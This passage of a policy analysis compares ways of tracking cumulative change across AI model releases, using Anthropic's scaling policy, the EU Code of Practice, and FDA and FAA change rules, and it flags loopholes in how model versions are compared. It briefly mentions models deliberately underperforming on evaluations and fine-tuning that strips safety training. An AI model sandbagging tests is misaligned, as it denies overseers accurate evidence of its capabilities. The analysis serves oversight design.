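| Making a piece of low-level code run faster | 73× | 58× | 372× | 449× | 300× |
| Making language-model training run faster | 3.0× | 2.8× | 51× | 69× | 4× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 6.15 | 6.54 | 4.78 | 5.68 | 5.3 |
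| Advanced tests passed in a compiler task | 9% | 7% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

Opus 4.1 was slightly worse than Opus 4 on all four tasks, and Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.7 on three. Anthropic may have changed how the models attempt the tasks, so small differences between the cards mean little. But the speed-up in training rose from below the threshold to about 17 times it, and a change in procedure is unlikely to explain that by itself.

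Opus 5 passed all but two of these thresholds, so Anthropic no longer relies on them to show that a model falls short of automating AI research. Instead it asks whether the model could replace Anthropic's own researchers and whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. After using Opus 5 in their daily work, staff judged it far from able to replace them, especially the senior ones. Both questions are about the model itself, so Anthropic doesn't depend on an earlier model's clearance for this risk. However, outsiders can't fully check the answers because the company, citing competition, publishes only some of its internal measures.

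For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic carries over a warning from an earlier model. It treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training because Opus 5 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which it already treated that way. This is much less dangerous than carrying over a clearance, because if the comparison is wrong, the likely result is unnecessary safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi agrees that the approach makes sense, despite complaining elsewhere that Mythos overshadows the risk evaluations of Opus.

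The review then depends on whether the safeguards are still strong enough. With ASL-3 protections in place for both models, Anthropic rated the remaining risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.8 and "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5. Dropping "very" may be only a change of phrasing, but someone who read only the Opus 5 card would not know about it.

A developer can also change the threshold. Between the cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause a catastrophe far worse than past ones. The new wording covers models that can replace the rare experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic regards this as a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that Anthropic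 has therefore weakened its policy.

The rewording probably made no difference to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold as originally worded, and Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview. The change matters more for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic assessed after it. Significant help that falls short of replacing a leading expert might have counted under the old wording but would not count now. Anyone using a threshold to compare successive models needs to check that the threshold's definition hasn't changed.

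### The version from which change is counted

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to publish an analysis of a new public model's catastrophic risks if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card counts. This trigger differs from the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.1. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

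The reference is therefore the most capable model analysed so far, and it can rise with every release. If Anthropic published a short voluntary analysis of each model, a series of small gains would never trigger the rule.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release whether or not this rule applies. The policy also requires a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. But the trigger for analysing an individual model now allows the kind of drift that the old trigger was designed to catch.

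California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) leaves a similar gap. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law does not specify which earlier version they must use for comparison, so a developer could compare each update only with the version before it.

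### Marginal risk

Reviewers can compare a model with everything already available, including competitors' products, instead of with its developer's earlier models. The danger the model adds to that baseline is its marginal risk. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower after accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

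The idea has a sound basis, because withholding one model protects few people if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on leading models.

Each release becomes part of what is already available. Suppose that existing models give an attacker a 1% chance of success and that every new model adds 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little, but after ten releases the chance is 3%. The releases don't have to come from the same company. One developer can justify a release by citing a rival's model, and the rival can then cite that release to justify a slightly more capable model. This recreates the predicate chains that ran through several device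 manufacturers, and no single developer is responsible for the total increase.

One way to stop the baseline from rising is to tie it to a fixed date. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a team could do with the model what it would otherwise need a leading expert for, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The comparison still measures added risk, but a competitor's 2026 model cannot make the risk added by a new Claude model look smaller.

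Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry-wide risk. In its Risk Reports, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

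When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy.

These rules make it harder to leave a high total risk unmentioned, but they don't limit that risk. Before 2026, the company had committed to keeping its own models' absolute risk at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Under the current policy, it can report a high absolute risk and still release the model.

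## Comparing every version with a fixed, fully assessed model

The most direct remedy for cumulative drift is to compare every later version with one fully assessed reference model, using the same margin each time. Reviewers may replace a test that has become too easy, but then they have to run the reference model on the new test too.

Suppose version 1 is the reference model, it passes 95% of a safety test, and the margin is 3 points. Every later version must then pass at least 92%. If each release loses 1 point, version 4 passes with 92% and version 5 fails with 91%. Reviewers who compared each version only with its predecessor would pass version 5 and every version after it, because each scores only 1 point lower than the one before.

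A mistaken pass also does less lasting damage with a fixed reference. Suppose a version with a true pass rate of 90% is accepted by chance. If the next version is compared only with that one, it can fall to 87% and still be accepted, whereas a fixed reference would still require 92%.

The reference model's score needs to be measured especially precisely because every later comparison depends on it. If reviewers measure it 1.4 points too low, they will let every later version fall 1.4 points further than they meant to. Testing the reference model once on 10,000 items instead of 1,000 cuts the standard error of its score from about 0.7 points to 0.2. If later versions are still tested on 1,000 items each, the standard error of the difference between a later version's score and the reference score falls from about 1 point to 0.7.

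### The EU's safe reference model

The European Union's voluntary rules for the most advanced AI models include a remedy of this kind. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out when a developer may rely on an earlier model's assessment. Its safety and security chapter covers large-scale risks from these models, such as help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

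According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

A signatory must complete a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" before releasing a model. The signatory identifies the model's risks, analyses each one (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It also describes the work in a Model Report for the European AI Office, which checks compliance.

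The developer can skip some of this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It makes the comparison for one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyber-attacks but not for biological weapons. For a given risk, the reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has completed the full process, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication is exempt from this condition.
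- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted if the developer built the model, or if it has everything it would need to assess the model in full, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model in three ways:

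- It looks for ways in which the new model could cause the harm, and must foresee none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
- It runs both models on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". The new model may not score higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if the risk does not materially increase.
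- It checks for known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. It must also have no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

When the developer compares scores and characteristics, it must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. This margin makes the comparison stricter, whereas the margin in a 510(k) or a drug trial makes those comparisons more lenient. A developer with noisy tests would need its new model to score clearly below the reference model.

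A comparison covers a single version of each model. Under the Code, a change in tools or safeguards creates a different version, even if the parameters stay the same. For example, a developer could not clear a version that lacks web access and apply the result to one that has it.

### What the developer can skip

Most of the duties that fall away involve outsiders:

- Independent evaluators don't have to test the model as part of the full process.
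- After release, the developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.
- The developer doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. This exemption applies only if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.

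The developer must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for the evaluations. The exemption therefore saves much less work than a device manufacturer saves by using 510(k) instead of premarket approval.

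Outsiders may have trouble finding out how often developers use the exemption, because a developer that relies on it sends its explanation to the AI Office and may not have to publish even a summary.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model that justifies the exemption or to complete the work it skipped. The FDA had no such rule for the pelvic meshes cleared by comparison with ProteGen, and those meshes stayed on sale after ProteGen had left the market.

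However, a developer can release several versions in six months. Anthropic released five versions of Opus in about that time in 2026. The developer's other duties continue during the six months, including the duty to restrict or withdraw any model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

### Whether an excused model can become a reference

Suppose a developer puts model A through the full process, and A solves 40 of 100 hacking challenges. Model B solves 42. The developer treats the increase as minor, finds B similarly safe to A and skips the independent evaluation. Model C solves 44. If the developer could use B as the reference for C, it could call this increase minor too, and do the same with a model D that solves 46. Each model would be close to its reference, but the developer would have recreated the predicate chain.

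The Code appears to rule out comparing C with B. A model released after the Code's publication can be a reference only if it has completed the full process, and B skipped part of it. The developer must therefore compare C with A, and the relevant increase is 4 challenges, not 2.

Measure 1.2 of the Code, which sets out the process, makes this less certain. It requires the full process before any model goes on the market, so B must have completed it in some sense. The developer could argue that B completed everything required of it, because the Code excused it from independent evaluation. On that reading, B could be the reference for C.

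The rule on lost references supports the stricter reading because it requires the developer to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. If the exempted work is part of the full process, B has not completed the process while that work remains undone. Measure 1.2 lets a developer avoid repeating earlier work, but only from previous assessments of the same model. By its own terms, the Code should also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, and a chain of excused models would work against that.

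The stricter reading is therefore more convincing, but a sentence stating that an excused model cannot be a reference would remove the doubt. A developer that wants to use B as a reference can avoid the problem by having independent evaluators test it after all.

### Weaknesses in the Code's tests

The Code's exception for older models resembles the decision to accept devices from before 1976 as predicates. Some AI models on the market in July 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, had been thoroughly assessed, but the exception doesn't require this. A developer could therefore compare a new model with one that nobody has fully assessed.

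The exception is probably less dangerous for AI than it was for devices. A new model cannot score higher than the reference by more than a negligible or minor amount, and models from before July 2025 are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The exception will therefore matter less as those older models fall further behind. It could still do harm if an old model had weak safeguards, because a new model with equally weak safeguards could pass.

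The allowance for minor increases is harder to judge, because the Code doesn't define "minor". Developers might disagree about whether the two extra hacking challenges that Opus 4.1 solved count as a minor increase. With a fixed reference, the allowance at least can't grow from release to release, because the developer measures every increase from the same model.

But the Code doesn't require every model in a series to be compared with the same reference model. The developer chooses among the eligible models, and it can switch to a more capable one once that model has completed the full process. That requirement prevents drift away from assessed models, though the level of risk can still rise.

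Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, a developer also seems free to use different references for different risks, such as one earlier model for biology and another for hacking. No earlier model would then have had the new model's combination of abilities, much as no earlier hip implant had combined the features of DePuy's ASR XL. The developer would have to notice any danger from the combination when it considered how the new model could cause harm.

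The comparison relies heavily on lightweight benchmarks, which may miss abilities that appear only in long tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored about the same on automated tests, but Mythos 5 did far better on a day-long protein-design project. If Opus 5, the newer model, had been the stronger one instead, the similar benchmark scores would have hidden the extra risk.

A low score helps the new model qualify, so the developer also has little incentive to find out whether better instructions or tools would raise the score. The Code addresses this by applying its ordinary testing standards to the benchmarks. Developers must use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's abilities and must reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms.

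A developer also only has to consider the differences it knows about. Independent evaluators might find others, but the exemption means the developer doesn't have to involve them. Its own staff must still do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

### How FDA counts changes to a manufacturer's own device

FDA also uses a temporary fixed reference when a manufacturer changes a cleared device. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) only if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to judge this when a device has changed several times.

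The manufacturer should compare the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). Suppose it makes five small changes, none of which needs a new 510(k) by itself. After the fifth, it should compare the device with the cleared version and consider the cumulative effect of all five changes. If it makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and then all of them together.

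In one of FDA's fictional examples, the manufacturer of a tube for heart-lung bypass surgery changed the layout of the label in 2012. Years later, the supplier stopped making the coated guidewire, and the manufacturer switched to an uncoated one. It compared the new version with the one FDA had cleared, listing both the label and the guidewire as differences. It concluded that it didn't need a new 510(k) and recorded its reasons.

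This comparison only determines whether the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k). If it does, FDA separately compares the changed device with a predicate to decide whether to clear it. The manufacturer should tell FDA about the change that made the new 510(k) necessary, and also about earlier changes it did not submit if the first 510(k) covered that kind of detail. For example, it would report a new warning on the label but not a different resistor on a circuit board.

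FDA's *The Special 510(k) Program* (2019) calls for the same list in a faster procedure for changes to a manufacturer's own device. The existing device serves as the predicate, and FDA generally reviews a summary of test results within 30 days. The list matters more here because reviewers have less time and don't see complete test reports.

Small unsubmitted changes therefore can't accumulate indefinitely if the manufacturer follows the guidance. But every new clearance moves the point of comparison. In another FDA example, a headache device is cleared once, then again with updated plates, and a third time with updated screws. The manufacturer then compares its next change with the third cleared version. Changes can still accumulate from one clearance to the next, as they did when DePuy made its metal hips larger. The cleared version may also never have had a full assessment, because a 510(k)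 compares a device with one already on the market.

The rule also relies on the manufacturer's judgement, which the Institute of Medicine committee had identified as a weakness. FDA's advice is not binding, although manufacturers must document design changes and show the records to FDA investigators on request. The 2017 guidance doesn't cover software changes, which FDA addresses separately. For AI, it is useful as an example of how to count a series of changes.

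The same rule would apply to many AI releases. FDA counts a significant improvement as well as a loss, so a manufacturer that intends to improve a device significantly will probably need a new 510(k). AI developers usually intend a major new version to be a significant improvement.

### Which version of an updated device can be a predicate

A manufacturer of AI-based medical software may want to update it too often to submit a 510(k) each time. In December 2022 Congress let FDA clear a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for AI-enabled software also cover how the manufacturer will develop and check each change and what effect the changes will have.

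For FDA to clear a plan for changes to a device under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, the device must be safe and effective even without the planned changes, and it must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes.

The same law prevents versions updated under a plan from being used as predicates. Suppose FDA clears version 1 with a plan, and the manufacturer releases versions 2, 3 and 4 under it. A manufacturer can name version 1 as the predicate for a new device, but not version 4. FDA states the same rule in slides about its draft guidance. If version 4 later received its own 510(k) clearance, it could presumably be a predicate, because FDA would then have reviewed it.

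This rule stops a changed device from serving as a predicate before FDA has reviewed the changes. It doesn't shorten the chain of predicates behind version 1, which may have reached the market by comparison with earlier devices.

The three sets of rules hold different things fixed:

| Rules | Point of comparison | Has it had a full assessment? | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A safe reference model that the developer chooses | Yes, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication | When the developer chooses another eligible model |
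| FDA, changes to a manufacturer's own device | The most recently cleared version | Not necessarily | At each new clearance |
| FDA, predicates with a change control plan | The version FDA cleared or approved before changes under the plan | Only if it went through premarket approval | Not when the manufacturer updates the device under the plan |

Of the three, only the EU Code generally requires a full assessment of the model at the starting point. FDA's rule on a manufacturer's own changes is clearer about how to count those changes, because it directs the manufacturer to consider their cumulative effect. An AI reviewer could combine the two by requiring a full assessment of the reference model and a list of everything that has changed since.

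### When the reference model gets old

Fleming's constancy assumption can also fail for a reference model, because users may find new ways around its safeguards or new software may let them do more with it.

Reviewers therefore have to keep checking the reference model after its full assessment. The Code supports this by linking the reference model's records to those of a newer model that relied on it. If a serious incident involves the reference model, the developer may have to update the newer model's Model Report. An incident with the newer model can also raise doubts about the reference. If the reference is only out of date, the developer can assess a newer model in full and use that instead.

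Old tests can also be too easy to measure improvement. If the reference model passes 98% of a hacking test, a new model that is much better at hacking can score at most 2 percentage points higher. The Code requires up-to-date benchmarks, so a developer can't keep using such a test just because old scores are available for it. But on a much harder test, the reference model might score close to zero, and reviewers might not know whether it lacked the ability or the test was faulty, as with Mythos Preview's zero on the DNA-design test. Tests whose items vary widely in difficulty reduce the problem, because both models can pass some items and fail others.

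To run new tests on the old model, reviewers need its parameters and the filters, tools, settings and standing instructions it had at release. Otherwise they may measure a change in the surrounding software rather than in the model. The Code requires developers to keep certain documents for at least ten years after release, but it has no matching requirement to keep the model in working order.

A developer can keep the reference model usable by storing the whole system and running it occasionally to check that it still works. Outside researchers usually can't, as Sunkavalli found when he lost access to Claude Sonnet 4. A regulator that relies on a fixed reference would need the developer to keep the old model available for testing after withdrawing it from sale.

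If nobody can run the reference any more, reviewers can use an intermediate version as a bridge between it and the new model. They might compare version 5 with the reference on an old test, and version 9 with version 5 on a new one. But each bridge adds measurement error, and the two tests may not measure the same thing. Using several bridges recreates the chain of comparisons that the fixed reference was meant to avoid.

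### More capable models and lost improvements

A fixed reference saves little work for a developer whose models improve quickly. If reviewers had used GPT-5 as the reference and allowed a gain of up to 5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5.2 would have passed, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would have failed. The Code sets a stricter limit, so even GPT-5.2 might have failed.

Failing the comparison only means that a model needs a full assessment, which more capable models need most. The comparison saves more work for minor updates and for cheaper models that are weaker than the developer's best. But the Code lists a model's number of users and how it is released among the possible sources of risk, so a developer shouldn't exempt even a weaker model from full assessment on test scores alone.

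Reviewers can also keep using a fixed reference for part of a more capable model's review. They might assess its hacking ability from scratch but still compare its refusals of harmful requests with the reference's. Releases are usually meant to increase capability, but that doesn't justify a decline in refusals.

The most serious drawback is that a fixed reference can hide the loss of later improvements. Suppose the reference passes 95% of a safety test, version 6 passes 99% and version 7 passes 93%. If a new version may score up to 3 points below the reference, version 7 is acceptable, although it fails seven times as many items as version 6. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, a rule that compared updates only with the first model also approved many that were worse than the model in use.

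FDA's rule on change control plans has the same limitation. A manufacturer of a new device still compares it with version 1 of an existing device, even if updates have made version 4 much better. Patients might then get a new product that is equivalent to its predicate, version 1, but worse than the version already in use.

Reviewers can catch such losses by also comparing each version with its predecessor. The rise in successful jailbreaks for Fable 5.1 showed up most clearly in that comparison. This adds little work, because reviewers will usually have the predecessor's results from the previous review. If a model falls too far below the fixed reference, the developer should have to fix it or assess it in full before release. If the model hasn't fallen that far but is worse than its predecessor, the developer might just have to explain why, since it may have accepted a small loss of safety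 on one measure for a larger gain on another.

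## Limiting the total change since the last full assessment

A cumulative cap limits how far a model lineage may change before it needs another full assessment. Reviewers keep a running total of the change since the last full assessment, and updates go through with lighter checks until the total reaches the cap. Reviewers use the cap only to judge whether the last full assessment still describes the current model well enough to rely on, whereas they use a fixed reference to judge whether a new version is acceptable.

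For example, suppose reviewers had fully assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and capped the total change since then at 5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5.2 was 3.8 points above GPT-5, so it would not have needed a full assessment. GPT-5.4 was 6.2 points above GPT-5, so it would have needed one, and reviewers would then have measured change from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was only 2.4 points above GPT-5.4, but GPT-6 Astra was 10.8 points above GPT-5.4 and would have needed another full assessment. Reviewers would have made two full assessments after GPT-5's, compared with one if they had compared each model only with its predecessor and three if they had compared each model with GPT-5.

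### What a cap consists of

Whoever writes a cap has to settle five things:

- a measure of change, such as points on a test
- a starting point, which should be the last fully assessed model
- a rule for adding changes together
- a limit
- what the developer must do when the total reaches the limit

How reviewers total the changes matters when a property changes and then returns to its earlier value. Suppose version 1 had a full assessment and refuses 96% of harmful requests, version 2 refuses 90%, and version 3 refuses 96% again. The net change from version 1 to version 3 is zero, but the two 6-point changes add up to 12 points if reviewers ignore their direction. With a cap of 8 points, version 3 needs a full assessment if the cap applies to that sum, but not if it applies to the net change.

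Net change is the better guide to how version 3 behaves on this test, but the sum better reflects how much the developer has altered the model. Version 3 may refuse a different 96% of the requests, or the training that restored the refusals may have changed something the test doesn't cover. Qwen's fairness scores rose and then fell back over three generations, for a net change of only 2.3 points but a sum of 46.3. Evidence about how the first generation treats different groups of people may therefore not apply to the third.

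A sum of changes also includes measurement error, because errors in either direction count as change. On a 1,000-item test with a pass rate of 95%, the scores of two equally good versions differ by about 0.8 percentage points on average. After 12 releases with no real change, the sum would be about 9 points. Reviewers who use a sum therefore need to exclude changes too small to distinguish from noise, or set a higher limit.

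### Anthropic's cap from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, included a cap of this kind for more than two years. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months.

Effective compute expresses a gain in capability as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. The developer may have achieved this with more computing power, better methods or both. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from later training and tools.

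Anthropic combined the 4x limit with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the alarm goes off at 100 units and the danger starts at 600. A model tested at 99 units doesn't set off the alarm, and the next test is due at 396 units. If training continues during that test, effective compute can grow by about another half before it reaches 600. With a 10x limit, the next test would not have come until 990 units, past the danger point. For riskier models, Anthropic suggested testing at every doubling or using a larger buffer.

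In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x limit but lengthened three months to six. It also stated the starting point explicitly, as the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had the same rule. A new comprehensive assessment was due if either of these conditions held:

- Automated tests in areas relevant to the risks showed a gain of at least 4x in effective compute.
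- Six months' worth of finetuning (training after the main run) and of other ways to get more out of a model, such as better prompts, had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate these gains. If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered an assessment.

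A comprehensive assessment was much more demanding than the automated tests. Staff had to work out how someone might misuse the model, test it without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and forecast how far results might improve before the next assessment. They were to try to finish within about a month of the model reaching the limit. If they could not show that the model was far enough below a dangerous level, Anthropic would act as though the model had reached that level and strengthen its safeguards.

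In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the extra time had helped staff bring out the models' abilities more fully. The company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.

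Critics accepted six months as reasonable for now, but they objected that Anthropic had promised to check "routinely" whether a new assessment was due, which set no deadline. They wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already contained that commitment, but it was unclear whether staff had to start or finish the assessment within six months.

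The critics also worried that once models were closer to being dangerous and were improving faster, a company could release a model based on tests it had run months earlier on a weaker one. Testing the final model before every release would prevent this, but it would delay releases and give staff a reason to hurry, which Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

Anthropic dropped the scheme in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite that relies on regular reports about the risks of all its deployed models.

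### Releases that each add 1.5x

Suppose a developer with a 4x limit fully assesses a model and then releases a series of successors, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

| Release after the full assessment | Counted from the assessed model | Counted from the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Second | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| Third | 3.4x | 1.5x |
| Fourth | 5.1x | 1.5x |

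If each release increases effective compute by 1.5x, the total increase since the assessed model crosses the limit at the fourth release. If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, the measured increase is always 1.5x and never reaches the limit. After ten releases, effective compute would be 58 times what it was at the full assessment, and no new assessment would be due. The time limit would fail in the same way if the clock restarted with every release, because a developer that released a new version every two months would never reach six months.

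If the limit is measured from the last fully assessed model, a developer can't avoid it by taking smaller steps. If each release multiplies effective compute by r and the limit is L, the developer needs a new assessment after ln L / ln r releases, rounded up. For a limit of 4x, that is four releases at 1.5x, eight at 1.2x and fifteen at 1.1x. Smaller steps allow more releases before the next assessment but only slightly more total change.

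Large steps between versions are harder to control. A version just under the 4x limit needs no assessment, and the next release can go well past it. With steps of 1.5x, the total can get close to 6x before an assessment is due, which Anthropic's original buffer would just have covered. With steps of 3x, it could get close to 12x. Anthropic's early promise to test during training as well as at release deals with this problem.

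The count restarts after each full assessment. In the example, the fifth release counts as a 1.5x increase over the fourth, and the next assessment is due at the eighth, when effective compute is about 26 times its original level. So the cap limits how far a lineage can move between full assessments, but not how far it can move in the long run.

Anthropic never had to apply the rule to a long series of Opus updates, because it assessed Opus 4.5 in detail after a single small update, Opus 4.1. The arithmetic shows that the rule was sound in principle, but this one case doesn't show whether Anthropic could have kept an accurate count over five or ten releases.

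### How aviation counts earlier changes

Aircraft regulators have more experience with adding up changes. In the United States, each aircraft design needs a type certificate and must meet a set of safety requirements called its certification basis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revises its safety requirements over time. Under its changed product rule, a manufacturer that changes a design must bring the affected parts up to the latest requirements, but can generally follow the older ones if the change is not "significant".

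The FAA issued this rule in 2000 because successive small changes had added up to significant differences from the original product, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) advises manufacturers on how to add up successive changes. In its example, a manufacturer has already increased an aircraft's weight by 4% and 3% without moving to newer requirements, and now wants to increase it by another 5%. It must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%. Increases in thrust and fuselage length accumulate in the same way.

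Changes are added up from the last time a newer version of the requirements was applied to the affected part of the aircraft, and this starting point can differ between requirements. In an FAA example, a manufacturer develops the X-100 into the X-200 and then the X-300. All three aircraft use the X-100's version of the requirement on how well the structure tolerates damage. If the manufacturer now changes the X-300 in a way that affects this requirement, it must also consider the relevant changes it made for the X-200 and the X-300, even if other requirements have been updated for the newer models.

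Several other parts of the guidance deal with ways in which a count can go wrong:

- **Splitting.** A manufacturer that plans a change in several stages should tell the FAA when it first applies, and the FAA judges all the stages together. If the FAA finds later that an application belongs to a series, it can reconsider the earlier decision.
- **Renaming.** A model's name doesn't determine whether a change is significant. The FAA notes that aircraft with the same name can be vastly different, because naming is a business decision.
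- **Reversing.** Taking out an earlier modification may itself count as a significant change, unless the manufacturer planned for its removal when the FAA first approved it.

The FAA sets no general numerical limit on changes to an aircraft. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the change invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The manufacturer proposes whether a change counts as significant, and the FAA decides. This is slower than checking a number, but it can account for changes that nobody thought to measure.

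When a change is significant, the manufacturer has to show that the changed and affected parts meet the latest requirements, except where this would be impractical or add little safety. This assesses only part of the aircraft, and the count of changes to those parts then restarts, so a manufacturer could update one part after another without the FAA reassessing the whole aircraft. To prevent this, the FAA can require a new type certificate if the changes are so extensive that most of the old evidence no longer applies, and it recognises that a series of changes can have this effect.

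An official advisory group wants to make this safeguard clearer. The present rule is based on how extensive the "proposed change" is. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends comparing the resulting aircraft with a "reference type design" instead. In one of its examples, a different number of main rotor blades, a 40% increase in maximum take-off weight and a new integrated set of instruments would together require a new type certificate for a helicopter. The FAA has not yet adopted the recommendation.

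| Part of the cap | Anthropic, version 2.2 | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Effective compute and calendar time | Whatever the change affects, such as weight or thrust |
| Starting point | The last comprehensively assessed model | The last update of the requirements for the affected part |
| Limit | 4x or six months | The FAA's judgement, guided by general criteria |
| At the limit | A comprehensive assessment | The latest requirements for the affected parts, or a new type certificate |

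Anthropic's cap was simpler and always led to another full assessment of the model. The FAA's approach covers more kinds of change, and an outside body makes the final decision. The FDA also asks device manufacturers to count their changes together, but leaves them to make the first judgement.

### Choosing what to measure

An aircraft's weight is easy to define and measure, but an AI model has no equivalent. Its risk depends on what it can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards surround it, and each can change without the others.

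Effective compute measures only capability. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that further training could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. The resulting model might answer requests the old one refused but be no better at coding or science, so its effective compute would barely change. Switching off a filter that screens requests about weapons wouldn't change effective compute at all.

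Even capability is hard to express as a single figure. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets, in areas such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question. An average can hide a large gain in one area. Suppose a developer tracks four areas, and effective compute rises 16x in one and 2x in each of the others. The geometric mean is about 3.4x, which is below the 4x limit despite the 16x gain in one area.

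A developer could instead set a separate cap for each property, much as the FAA keeps separate counts for different requirements. It might allow a 4x increase in effective compute for each dangerous ability and a loss of 3 points on each test of refusals, and treat the removal of any filter as enough on its own to require a new assessment. This would catch more changes but also cause more false alarms. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change over the limit, the chance that at least one will do so is 64%.

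Separate caps also don't account for combinations of gains. A model just below the limits on hacking, planning long tasks and avoiding detection could be much more dangerous than a model that had gained in only one of them. As the committee's helicopter example suggests, reviewers could require a full assessment when several measures are close to their limits, even if none has crossed its limit.

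A limit based on calendar time avoids having to choose a measure of change. It also accounts for progress outside the model, because people keep finding better prompts and building better tools for models whose parameters haven't changed. This is why Anthropic applied its check to existing models as well as new ones. But the amount of change in six months varies a lot. At the average pace of OpenAI's record-setting models between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, six months brought about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If progress doubled in speed, it would bring about 16. A time limit that is safe one year can therefore be too long the next. It might also put a small model that has hardly changed through a full assessment for little benefit.

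### Splitting and relabelling changes

A cap gives developers a reason to make changes look smaller. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and a developer makes three modifications that each use 20%. If the rule applies to each one separately, none of them triggers an assessment, but together they use 60%. The rule needs to count successive modifications together. It also needs to keep the original model's compute as the denominator, because later modifications become a smaller percentage if the developer adds the compute from earlier ones to the denominator.

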